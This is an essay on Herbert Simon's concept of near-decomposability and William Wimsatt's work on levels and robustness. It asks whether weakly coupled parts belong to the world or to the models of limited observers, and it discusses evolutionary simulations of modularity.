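# Whether near-decomposability belongs to the world or to the models of limited observers

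## What near-decomposability is and what is in dispute

A system is nearly decomposable if it divides into parts whose members interact strongly with one another and the interactions between parts are weak but not zero. In a company, for example, two people in the same department usually deal with each other more than two people in different departments do, but the departments still affect one another.

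The best-known account of near-decomposability is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who then taught administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The paper builds on a theorem that Simon and the economist Albert Ando had published a year earlier. It is still highly regarded. In *The Architect of Complexity*, which introduces the paper in a collection of founding papers on complexity, the ecologist Simon Levin credits Herbert Simon with finding similarities between fields that go "well beyond metaphor".

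Scientists often describe the world as a set of weakly connected parts, and the dispute is about why such descriptions work. The world may really come in such parts, or creatures with limited senses and memories may notice mainly the systems that do, and miss or misdescribe the others. Simon raised this question himself. He and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, who took the idea further, both thought the structure was largely real, and both allowed that the observer contributes something to it.

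### Rooms and cubicles

Simon led up to his definition of near-decomposability with the example of a gas. In a rare gas the forces between molecules are negligible, so a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone. Simon called such a system decomposable. As the gas grows denser, it passes through a range in which these forces are weak but no longer negligible, and in that range the system is nearly decomposable.

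His main example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly, so it exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The walls between the rooms insulate well, though not perfectly. Partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles, each with a thermometer. At the start, the temperature varies widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room are at almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

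Simon described the process with a matrix, a square table of numbers. The entry *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. It is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside one room, and small if the wall of a room separates them. Simon filled in the numbers for a case with three rooms, A, B and C, and eight cubicles:

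| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **C1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |
| **C2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
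| **C3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | – |

All the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room. Outside the blocks no entry exceeds 2. Simon took a small number, ε (epsilon), as the upper bound on the entries outside the blocks, and he called a matrix of this form nearly decomposable. In the table ε is 2, a fiftieth of the coupling across a partition. (A coupling is an interaction by which the state of one part affects the state of another.)

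Simon drew two propositions from such matrices. In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each part's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

In the table, cubicle A2 exchanges heat with its neighbours in room A at a combined rate of 200 per degree, and with room B at a combined rate of 2. So for the first few hours, room A settles towards its own average almost as if room B were absent. Once each room has a single temperature, the four small couplings between A and B act as one coupling of 6 (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) on the difference between the two room temperatures, and it no longer matters which cubicle touches which. Three temperatures are then enough to describe the system, where eight were needed before.

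According to *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, a paper on automating this kind of simplification, Simon and Ando proved these two propositions for nearly decomposable matrices that have one significant characteristic root for each part. A characteristic root is a number that determines how quickly one pattern of differences in the system dies away. In the building, the condition means that when a room is left to itself, its average temperature changes slowly while every difference inside it fades fast. In 1977 Courtois added an analysis of the approximation error for stochastic matrices, whose entries are probabilities. The two propositions follow for any system whose matrix has the right form, but the mathematics doesn't show which real systems have one.

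### How small is small enough

Simon thought that many real systems are nearly decomposable. He wrote that such systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are far from rare in nature, where systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer. He found the pattern in economies, where the price of a good depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few other goods, plus some broad totals such as the average price level. He admitted that consumption is an exception, since it is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy, and he loosened the definition to allow for it. In organisations, he thought, departmental boundaries serve much the same purpose as the walls of the building.

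Yet Simon added that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon". Fewer systems qualify under a stricter ε. The choice of ε can also determine what the parts are. His example is a chemical system, with atomic nuclei as the elements and the strengths of the bonds between them as the entries of the matrix. Covalent bonds are the strongest, at roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, followed by hydrogen bonds at about 10 and van der Waals forces at less. If ε is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the system divides into molecules. If ε is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules held together by hydrogen bonds count as a single part. The chemist chooses the cut-off, although the bond strengths are facts of chemistry.

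Simon's "empty world hypothesis", his generalisation of near-decomposability, similarly combines a claim about things with a claim about descriptions. The first is that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things". The second is that an observer needs to take account of only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions for a "tolerable description of reality". Whether a description is tolerable depends on its purpose and on how much error is acceptable. A description that a heating engineer finds tolerable may be useless to someone who wants to know which cubicle a draught comes from. The claim about things does not settle how much error is acceptable, so a person could accept that most connections are weak and still reject the claim about descriptions for a particular job.

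### The chicken and the egg

Simon discussed the observer's role in a short passage on why people can understand complex systems. He wrote that many of these systems are nearly decomposable and hierarchic, meaning that they consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. This structure helps people to understand, describe and even see them. If there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, he added, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would require tracking their elementary parts in a detail "beyond our capacities of memory or computation".

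Simon did not try to settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because its non-hierarchic aspects elude us. He had already argued, with a parable about two watchmakers, that complex things evolve far faster when they can build on stable subassemblies. For that reason he thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth", though "it may not be the whole truth".

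Both possibilities could be true, with evolution filling the world with nearly decomposable systems and observers overlooking many systems that are not. When Simon reported that nearly decomposable systems are common and densely connected ones rare, he was counting systems that people had already noticed and described. If people tend to miss densely connected systems, his count makes them look rarer than they are. The evolutionary argument does not have this weakness, because it concerns how systems form, not which ones people notice. That may be why Simon rested his "half the truth" on it.

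Simon's chicken-and-egg passage is about hierarchy, while the mathematics is about near-decomposability. Early in his discussion he claimed only that at least some kinds of hierarchic system can be approximated as nearly decomposable, but a few pages later he dropped the qualification and summed up that "hierarchies have the property of near decomposability". A system can have parts within parts and still have strong links between them, so evidence of hierarchy is not in itself evidence of weak coupling.

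Simon's dispute with the physicist Walter Elsasser shows what is at stake. Elsasser had argued that the effects of microscopic structure average out in a crystal but not in a living cell, where the structural details of protein molecules will, given enough time, influence the cell at every level. Simon called this a fallacy. He replied that the aspects of microstructure that govern an organism's slow development can be separated from those that govern the cell's quick chemistry, so there is no reason to despair of untangling the causes. But his reply assumes that the cell is nearly decomposable, which is more or less what Elsasser was denying, and only measurements on cells could settle the disagreement.

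Simon later leaned towards the view that near-decomposability belongs to the world. In his abstract for *Modularity* (2000), the programme of a workshop at the Konrad Lorenz Institute (KLI) in Austria, he asked why complexity "in our universe" generally takes a nearly decomposable form, which assumes that it does. He again answered with evolution, though he called the answer still far from complete. Others start from the observer. Werner Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, treats near-decomposability as an offshoot of bounded rationality, Simon's thesis that real agents decide with limited knowledge and limited computing power. On this account, humans can understand only decomposable systems. Callebaut then goes through objections to Simon's evolutionary story, including Wimsatt's, and concludes that "the verdict is open".

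### Three questions in one

Part of the trouble is that the dispute runs three questions together.

Measurement can settle whether the weak couplings are really weak. Anyone with a heat-flow meter could check the entries in Simon's table, and once people agree on what to measure, the answer does not depend on who does the measuring.

*Is one partition privileged?* A partition is a way of dividing a system into parts. In the table, the division into rooms is hard to dispute. Any ε from 2 up to just under 100 yields the same three rooms, because no coupling has a strength between 2 and 100. Other systems have no such gap, or have members that belong to several parts at once. Daniel Little's blog post *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of labour unions and business lobbies, which play a significant part in the politics of modern democracies but are not contained within the state. A single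 lobby may influence both a government department's policies and the business strategy of a healthcare system. An analyst who draws the boundary around politics and another who draws it around healthcare will both include the lobby, and neither is mistaken.

Whether it is safe to ignore the couplings depends on the purpose, even in the building. An engineer forecasting the next few hours can treat the walls between rooms as perfect insulators and be nearly right. For a forecast of next week that assumption is badly wrong, because over several days the same weak couplings bring the whole building to one temperature. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections that cut across a hierarchy matter less than the others. He argued that these connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general.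 The heat equations are linear, so halving a coupling halves the heat that crosses the wall at a given difference in temperature. But in a system with thresholds, a slight push can set off a large change if the system is already close to a threshold. Cilliers suggested thinking of complex systems as "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time".

A single system can get different answers to these questions. The building has weak couplings and an obvious partition, but ignoring the couplings is still unsafe for anyone who plans a week ahead. The lobby's partition is unclear, yet an analyst who wants to predict one vote may do perfectly well by treating the lobby as part of politics. The claim that near-decomposability "belongs to the observer" is therefore too coarse to judge. It is true of safety, at least in part, because safety always depends on someone's purpose and tolerance for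 error. It is much harder to defend as a claim about the strength of couplings.

The difference matters most when one observer can measure and compute far more precisely than another. A planner, an agent that chooses its actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes, might have this advantage over people. If people see a boundary because almost nothing crosses it, the planner will gain little from its extra precision. But if they see one because they cannot keep track of what crosses it, the planner may find interactions there that it can use.

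Simon's paper contains an example of the second kind, though he used it to make a point about problem solving. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, someone who hears the clicks can set the dials one at a time and needs about five hundred attempts, while anyone who can't hear them still has to search blindly.

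There is some reason to expect ordinary boundaries to hide smaller gains of this kind. In another abstract for the KLI workshop, the economists Luigi Marengo, Corrado Pasquali and Marco Valente described a model in which agents split a problem into smaller problems and solve them separately. Splitting gives the best result only when the smaller problems are totally independent. Otherwise there is a trade-off between a good solution and a decentralised one. People accept that trade-off because they cannot handle the whole problem at once, and a planner that could would not have to. But the click helps only because it is a reliable sign of the right setting, and sharper hearing would not help if random noise drowned it out.

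## Simon's argument that complex things evolve in weakly coupled parts

The case for placing near-decomposability in the world starts from how complex things form. Simon made it with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers often interrupt them by telephone. Tempus eventually loses his shop because his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, and he has to start again. Hora prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

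Simon supposed that a watchmaker has one chance in a hundred of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts without an interruption, so he finishes only about 44 watches in every million attempts. Hora must add only ten and succeeds nine times out of ten. Simon then combined three ratios. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, compared with five for Hora. But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), where Tempus completes one. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

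An exact calculation, which is not in Simon's paper, gives about half that. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each addition, a watchmaker who needs *n* additions in a row will make ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/*p* additions on average, including the wasted ones. This is about 2.3 million for one of Tempus's watches and about 1,170 for one of Hora's, a factor of nearly 2,000. Simon's figure is higher because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although the nine in ten that succeed take ten parts.

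The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings, as the same formula shows for rarer calls:

| Chance of interruption per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 times |

If a phone call interrupts only one in 10,000 additions of a part, Tempus is slightly faster than Hora, because Hora has the extra work of joining subassemblies. Stable subassemblies matter a great deal only when disturbances are frequent relative to the size of the thing being built.

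Simon read the parable as a model of evolution. Parts drift into a small volume and drift apart again unless they happen to form a stable arrangement. No one has to intend the result, because stable arrangements last longer and become material for larger ones. On this model, the time evolution needs grows with the number of levels, so single cells might take about as long to evolve into many-celled organisms as large molecules took to evolve into single cells. This requires many subassemblies to form at the same time, as they can in a solution full of molecules. Hora works alone, so the time he needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts.

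Simon told readers not to take the numbers seriously. He called the assumptions "not particularly realistic" but thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. He then argued that the complex systems we see are mostly hierarchic because, among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve."

### Why the links between parts should be weak

Simon's watchmaker parable is about whether parts hold together during assembly, and it leaves open how strongly they interact afterwards. Hora's subassemblies stay intact when a phone call interrupts him, but in the finished watch they drive one another, and if one jams the whole watch stops. So a part can be stable by itself and still be tightly coupled to its neighbours.

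Simon expects weak links between parts because an atom can form only a limited number of strong bonds. An oxygen atom can form two, and bonding with another oxygen atom "uses up" this capacity, which is why oxygen molecules do not clump together. A water molecule also has no capacity left for covalent bonds, but its shape gives it an uneven electric charge, so it interacts weakly with dissolved salts. Once strong forces have built the parts, only weaker forces are left to connect them. Bond energies fit this account, since a typical covalent bond is eight to ten times as strong as a hydrogen bond.

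Simon found the same pattern in astronomy. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges balance out within small bodies, so gravity matters far more between planets and stars. Smaller systems also tend to move faster. Simon listed wave numbers, which are proportional to frequency, of 1 to 100 per centimetre for molecular rotation and 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> for vibrations at the surface of atomic nuclei. His two propositions describe this separation between short-run and long-run behaviour.

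These facts do not depend on the observer's memory or patience, and they are the strongest part of Simon's case. But they apply only where the capacity for strong bonds runs out. A chain of carbon atoms can always add another atom at either end, and a crystal can grow in the same way. In a diamond, strong bonds connect every atom to its neighbours, so no group of atoms forms a weakly coupled part. Simon still counted diamonds and nylon as hierarchies, in a limiting sense. That protects his claim that complex things are hierarchic, but it weakens the connection between hierarchy and weak coupling.

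Simon thought that time limits social ties as bonding capacity limits chemical ones. A person can carry on only one conversation at a time and can have only so many friends. If two departments rarely talk because their members have no time, the coupling between them really is weak, and an observer with a perfect memory would also find little communication between them. The limits of human minds can therefore create weak couplings in the world as well as hide strong ones from observers.

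Cilliers doubted that cross-cutting connections matter as little as Simon assumed, but he accepted the evolutionary half of the argument. He agreed that it is much more efficient for complex systems to consist of subsystems, and he called hierarchy an essential feature of complex systems. The chemistry of bonds supports Simon's assumption for molecules, but the assumption needs other support for cells and economies.

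### Dividing a whole into parts

The parable also covers only one way for a complex thing to arise. Simon gave a political example of it, in which Philip assembled a Macedonian empire and his son Alexander combined it with Persia and other territories. When Alexander died, the combined empire broke up into some of the major units that had gone into it. Simon left historians to decide whether anyone could learn from such cases.

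Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, cite a late remark by Simon that near-decomposability in economic life usually comes from dividing something that was previously fully integrated. A growing firm, for example, splits its work between new departments. The watchmaker argument doesn't explain such cases, because no stable subassemblies existed beforehand.

Egidi and Marengo considered two other explanations. The first is Adam Smith's, that the division of labour is efficient. They objected that this explains why there are parts, but not why the parts form a hierarchy or why the division ever stops. The second rests on the same trade-off as Marengo's model of split problems, in that people guess at a way of dividing a problem that is too complex for them and almost inevitably ignore some real interdependencies.

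If this is right, the boundaries inside a firm partly reflect what its founders and managers could not work out. Two departments may exchange so few messages that anyone with an accurate count would call them weakly coupled, yet the best decision in one may still depend on what the other decides.

In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) gave a later version of the evolutionary argument that does not depend on assembly. He argued that under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others. Egidi and Marengo's explanation was that most variations are errors, and an organism survives more of them if the damage stays inside one part. They also argued that ready-made parts speed up the search but put some results out of reach. Monkeys with tiles that carry English words are far more likely to produce a line of Shakespeare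 than monkeys with pencil and paper, but they cannot produce a drawing by Leonardo.

### What simulated evolution produces

Biologists call a network modular if it contains clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) says that biologists have reported modules at every scale from proteins and genes to ecosystems, but it claims only that natural and man-made systems use modularity "to a non-zero extent". Most tests of explanations for why modules evolve are computer simulations, since nobody can watch modules evolve over millions of years.

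In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated networks toward either a fixed goal or a series of goals that combined the same subproblems in new ways. The networks with a fixed goal came out non-modular. Those with changing goals evolved a separate module for each subproblem, and they adapted quickly to each new goal by rewiring the connections between modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) captured the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

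Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, noted that under a fixed goal even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it less modular and fitter. Selection can therefore favour links between modules, which is a difficulty for Simon's argument. Parter and colleagues also looked for the effect of changing goals in nature, and found that the metabolic networks of bacteria from changing environments tended to be more modular. This is a correlation, and changing environments may differ from stable ones in other ways.

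Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, objected that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change often enough. They tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a by-product of selection for short connections. Their networks had an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both its left and its right half. A network can check each side separately and then combine the answers. Selection rewarded only correct answers in one condition and also favoured short connections in the other, though this second criterion counted only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000.

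The team measured modularity with a score called *Q*. To compute it, a program splits a network into modules as well as possible, then compares the number of connections inside the modules with the number expected in a random network.

| | Performance and connection cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (*Q*) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
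| Median performance | 100% | 98% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 12 | 222.5 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already solved the original problem perfectly, so the difference in adaptation does not simply reflect a difference in starting quality. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, including many high-cost ones with no modules, and the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular. Selection for performance alone therefore gives neither kind an advantage.

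The penalty on connections raised modularity even on a problem that does not divide into parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, though modularity was lower than on the retina task. Some boundaries between modules may therefore result from the penalty and correspond to nothing in the task. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that simulated networks became both modular and hierarchical, with nested parts, when connections were penalized. Without the penalty they did not become hierarchical, even when the task was.

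How far this applies to living things depends on whether their connections carry a fitness penalty. Clune and colleagues thought the evidence was strongest for blood vessels and nervous systems, where connections are physical and several studies suggest that evolution has minimised their total length. For networks of genes, proteins and metabolic reactions, they offered only possible penalties, such as the limited space for regulating molecules to bind to a stretch of DNA, and left these to be tested later.

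Other simulations had mixed results. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner obtained modules without fluctuating goals by requiring gene networks to acquire new patterns of activity while keeping their old ones. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* later found that this effect was larger in gene networks with fewer connections. But changing goals are evidently not enough in every model. In the host and parasite simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target alternated, but modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or in a variant where only half of the genes took part in the contest.

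### Few links and weak links

Even the positive results fall short of Simon's claim in one respect, because the simulated networks evolved links between modules that were few but not weak. Egidi and Marengo pointed out that interactions inside a part can be more "intense" than interactions between parts by being stronger, faster or more widespread. The *Q* score measures only how widespread they are, because it counts connections and ignores their strength. In the networks of Clune and colleagues, every connection had a strength of 1 or 2, so the weakest was half as strong as the strongest. In Simon's building, by contrast, no coupling between rooms is more than a fiftieth of the coupling across a partition.

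A further study by Alon and others, *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, comes closer to Simon's definition. They compared two ways a mutation might change the strength of an interaction. If a mutation adds a random number, weak interactions drift as fast as strong ones. If it multiplies the strength by a random number, which they considered a better model of biological mutation, an interaction close to zero tends to stay there. When the goals divided into separate groups of inputs and outputs, multiplication produced modules and addition did not. On this account, weak couplings can persist because of the way mutation works, even if their weakness doesn't benefit the organism.

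Selection can also tie parts together. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, simulated gene networks in which some connections had many more downstream effects than others. They assumed that losing a connection did more harm the more elements depended on it. Mutation removed about half of the original connections, nearly all of them ones on which little else depended. The rest became hard to change because changing any of them would disturb so much else. Wimsatt and Schank also found interactions between genes that one would have expected to be independent, and thought these would make it harder for modules to evolve separately. They nevertheless thought that continued evolution probably requires modules.

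Speakers at ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, applied the same point to Simon. They warned that intuitions like his "may be misleading", because selection can link apparently unrelated elements in an interaction that spans the whole organism. The ecologist Richard Levins, whom Wimsatt quotes, had earlier described systems whose subsystems "have evolved together and are not even obviously separable". The parts in Simon's parable are stable before they meet, whereas parts that evolve together can become so dependent on one another that they are hard to separate.

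These results give little reason to expect weak coupling in a system optimised for performance on one fixed task with no penalty for connections. Artificially evolved circuits are an obvious place to look for exceptions to Simon's pattern. But the simulations were small, with at most 23 nodes in the retina networks. The networks selected for performance alone also usually did slightly worse than the modular ones, because the search often got stuck. Clune and colleagues nevertheless accepted that the best possible non-modular design is usually thought to outperform the best modular one. A search that did not get stuck might therefore find better designs among densely connected networks, which tend to be lost when connections are penalised.

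## Wimsatt on levels, perspectives and causal thickets

The networks in these simulations had one kind of element and one kind of connection, so a program could search for a single best division into modules. An animal is harder to divide because anatomists, biochemists and physiologists each split it into parts differently, and the boundaries of those parts often don't coincide.

Wimsatt built his account of complexity on this mismatch in *Complexity and Organization* (1974). In it he took up Simon's remark that someone can believe in principle that the parts explain the whole and still have to study the whole in practice. The question grew out of his earlier work on biological function, where, he later recalled, he had asked how functions map onto anatomical and physical parts.

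The paper distinguished two kinds of complexity, which Wimsatt summarised twenty years later in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994). Both depend on perspectives, the sets of variables that scientists use to divide a system into parts and to explain some of its behaviour. A system is descriptively complex if the parts that different perspectives pick out overlap without coinciding or fitting inside one another. It is interactionally complex if strong interactions link the parts of one perspective to those of another, so scientists need more than one perspective to solve many problems about it.

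### One body, three sets of parts

The control of blood sugar is an example of both. The pancreas releases insulin, and the liver and muscles respond by taking up sugar from the blood.

| Way of dividing the body | Some of its parts | Where the boundaries fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Pancreas, liver, muscles | Around each organ |
| Function | Control of blood sugar, digestion | Each function spans several organs, and both use the pancreas and the liver |
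| Chemistry | Breakdown of glucose, production of insulin | The first happens in nearly every cell, the second only in certain cells of the pancreas |

The three partitions do not coincide, so the body is descriptively complex. The mismatch has limits, though. In *Functional complexity in organisms*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2000) accepted that one part may serve several functions, but argued that organisms with more types of part should generally have more functions.

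Whether the body is interactionally complex depends on a tolerance, the largest effect that an observer is willing to treat as zero. Suppose, with invented numbers on the scale of Simon's table, that neighbouring cells in one organ have a coupling of 100, insulin couples the pancreas to the liver and muscles at 20, and no other coupling between organs exceeds 2. With a tolerance of 30, the observer can treat each organ as separate, and the anatomist's partition is good enough. With a tolerance of 10, the pancreas, liver and muscles merge into one part, which matches a function but not the anatomist's partition. The same body, with the same couplings, is therefore interactionally simple at a tolerance of 30 and complex at a tolerance of 10.

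Wimsatt accepted that the right tolerance depends on the job, as it does with Simon's building. He wrote that problems usually arise from purposes, so a system can be simple for some purposes and complex for others.

A system can have one of the two kinds of complexity without the other. Mismatched partitions cause trouble only when important interactions cross between them. A county's soil map and its bus map, for example, have different boundaries, but hardly anyone who plans a bus route needs to know about the soil.

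### A test for what is real

If several partitions fit the same body, a realist has to explain which of the parts exist. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine preferred what he called a desert ontology, with as few kinds of thing as possible. Wimsatt compared the world to a tropical rain forest instead and proposed a test for what it contains. A thing is robust, and so probably real, if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways. He took the idea from Levins and applied it to properties, relations and whole levels as well as to objects.

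The test relies on probability. If three independent methods each go wrong one time in five, all three will go wrong together only one time in 125. A long chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable with each step. If each of ten steps is right 95 times in 100, the whole chain is right only about 60 times in 100. Wimsatt thought philosophers had relied too heavily on such chains, and he found it ironic that René Descartes, who tried to derive everything from a few secure foundations, had started from robust ones. Descartes held that shape and extension really belong to objects, while colour and taste arise in the perceiver, and people can detect shape by both sight and touch but colour only by sight.

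The walls between the rooms in Simon's building easily pass the test, because we could detect them with thermometers, by consulting a floor plan or by knocking.

Agreement among methods can mislead when the methods are less independent than they look, a problem Wimsatt called pseudo-robustness. For example, the designers of newer IQ tests chose questions partly for their agreement with older tests, so agreement between the tests was weak evidence that they measured intelligence.

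His best-known case is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Many mathematical models seemed to show that it had almost no effect. Their agreement was weak evidence, according to a review of Wimsatt's 2007 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, because the models commonly assumed that migrants from all groups enter one pool, from which new groups draw their members at random. This assumption virtually guarantees that group selection will fail, whatever else the model contains. The theorists had adopted it because it made the mathematics tractable, so their shared error came from a limit on what they could compute.

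More varied methods can expose a mistake of this kind. Biologists once believed that bacteria contained an organelle called the mesosome, which appeared under the microscope after several treatments. But its size and number varied with the treatment in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell. By the mid-1980s researchers knew how to produce or avoid it, and they had strong evidence that preparing the samples folded the cell membrane. Wimsatt followed the philosopher Sylvia Culp, who argued that robustness had worked in the end, because support for the organelle stopped growing while several kinds of evidence continued to support the view that it was an artefact.

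Weak coupling is harder to test by checking whether several methods agree. With the mesosome, several methods detected something that wasn't there, whereas an observer who calls a coupling negligible is reporting that nobody found much crossing the boundary. Ten methods that all fail to find a coupling are weak evidence against it if none of them could have detected it. Robustness is therefore better evidence that a boundary exists than that nothing crosses it.

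### Levels as peaks of regularity

Wimsatt wanted to count levels of organization among the things that are real. A level is a family of things, usually of similar size and behaviour, that interact mainly with one another. People live at one level, where they deal with other people, tables and computers, and hardly ever with individual cells or a single memory chip.

Wimsatt came closest to defining levels when he called them local peaks of regularity and predictability among all the ways in which matter could be organised. He drew them as a wave on a graph of regularity against size, with size on a logarithmic scale. The peaks are sharp for atoms and molecules, but they become lower and broader and start to overlap towards organisms and ecosystems. He thought theorists work at the peaks because simple theories are easiest to build there. He also sketched a world with no levels, but thought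 Simon's argument about stable subassemblies ruled it out.

Wimsatt argued that levels are not just a convention. If they were, people could choose a tidier scheme in which a new level begins whenever two similar things combine, so that things at each level contain twice as many particles as those at the level below. Cell division fits this scheme for the first few divisions of an embryo. Then the cells begin to specialise, it starts to matter which are on the inside, and different lines of cells divide at different rates. In an organism with many cells, the total number of cells is no closer to a power of two than chance would make it, and the working units do not follow the doubling either. Hardly any regularities involve the groups that repeated doubling produces.

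This is a good argument against the view that levels are pure convention, since the scheme fails despite being simple and convenient. It does not show that only one scheme succeeds, because a partition can be non-arbitrary without being the only good one. Anatomy and physiology, for example, divide the same body differently, yet both capture real regularities in it.

Wimsatt also gave an example of a division that does depend on the observer. A speck of dust in a gas jitters because molecules hit it unevenly, an effect known as Brownian motion. Someone watching it through a microscope sees short straight runs with sudden turns between them. A turn usually comes from a cluster of collisions whose combined push is large enough to notice, rather than from a single collision. What is noticeable depends on the light, the magnification and the watcher's eyesight, so an animal with different eyes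 might divide the same path at other points. Wimsatt gave this as one reason why people do not count the clusters as things, the other being that the clusters are not stable.

His reasoning suggests that a boundary is more likely to belong to the world if it stays the same for observers with very different senses and instruments, and that it belongs at least partly to the observer if it changes from one observer to another.

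Levels are also regular because most small changes below them make no difference. The pressure of a gas stays steady while its molecules constantly rearrange, so nearly all the rearrangements must leave the pressure unchanged. Heredity was a harder case for Wimsatt, because small genetic changes can have large effects, as in sickle-cell anaemia, and genes usually interact. Siblings typically differ at thousands or tens of thousands of places in their genomes. Yet children resemble their parents far more than these facts alone might suggest, and most genetic changes have no readily discernible effect. Wimsatt argued that evolution as biologists know it would be impossible without this stability. Selection has produced the stability, which would exist even if nobody were studying heredity.

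In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* (2023), Wimsatt called these regularities "sloppy" and "gappy", meaning they hold within tolerances and have exceptions. He thought they would survive any future scientific revolution because they do not depend on the fine details that a new theory might revise.

### "Almost Kantian"

In 1994 Wimsatt called levels a "deep, non-arbitrary" feature of the natural world. He added that almost any world would have them if it could produce intelligent beings who could inhabit or understand it. He said this gives levels an "almost Kantian flavor". Immanuel Kant held that space, time and causal order are forms the mind brings to experience. On his view, people can be sure that everything they experience will have these forms, but cannot know what things are like in themselves.

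The addition limits what we can infer from finding levels. If only worlds with levels contain observers, every observer will find levels, however rare such worlds are among the possible ones. Wimsatt came close to this thought at the end of his paper, where he asked whether a universe made up entirely of tangled causes might be the normal case and our ordered one the exception. He answered that people could not exist in a universe of tangled causes.

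But levels could be necessary for intelligent life and still exist independently of it. Similarly, anyone who looks for breathable air will find some, because people without it do not live long enough to look, but their lungs did not make the air. Read this way, Wimsatt's sentence makes one claim about this world and another about which worlds have observers, and the two are compatible.

Each verb in the second claim has different support. Simon argues that a world that produces intelligent beings needs stable parts for evolution to build on. A world that they can inhabit has to be regular enough for them to find food and avoid danger. Neither requirement depends much on how intelligent the beings are, but the requirement for understanding does, because a mind with far more memory than a human one might make sense of a world with fewer or messier levels. Simon's worry about what escapes our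 observation therefore applies again to the part of the claim about understanding.

A more important limitation is that Wimsatt's claim concerns whole worlds. A world needs levels somewhere to produce observers, but not everywhere. An intelligent species could evolve from sharply separate molecules and cells and then build an economy with no clear levels. So even if the claim is true, it gives no reason to trust any particular boundary, such as the one between two industries or academic disciplines.

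Wimsatt was mostly a realist about levels. He thought language and theories have layers because nature does, and that recent philosophy had the relationship backwards. He made an exception for human affairs, where people act on their concepts and so build them into the world. For example, a firm's departments exist because someone drew a chart and the staff behave accordingly. In his 2023 essay, he dismissed the Kantian difficulty in a sentence, on the grounds that people are themselves "intrinsically and objectively in the world". That is a reason to think human categories reflect something real, but it doesn't show that they capture everything that matters.

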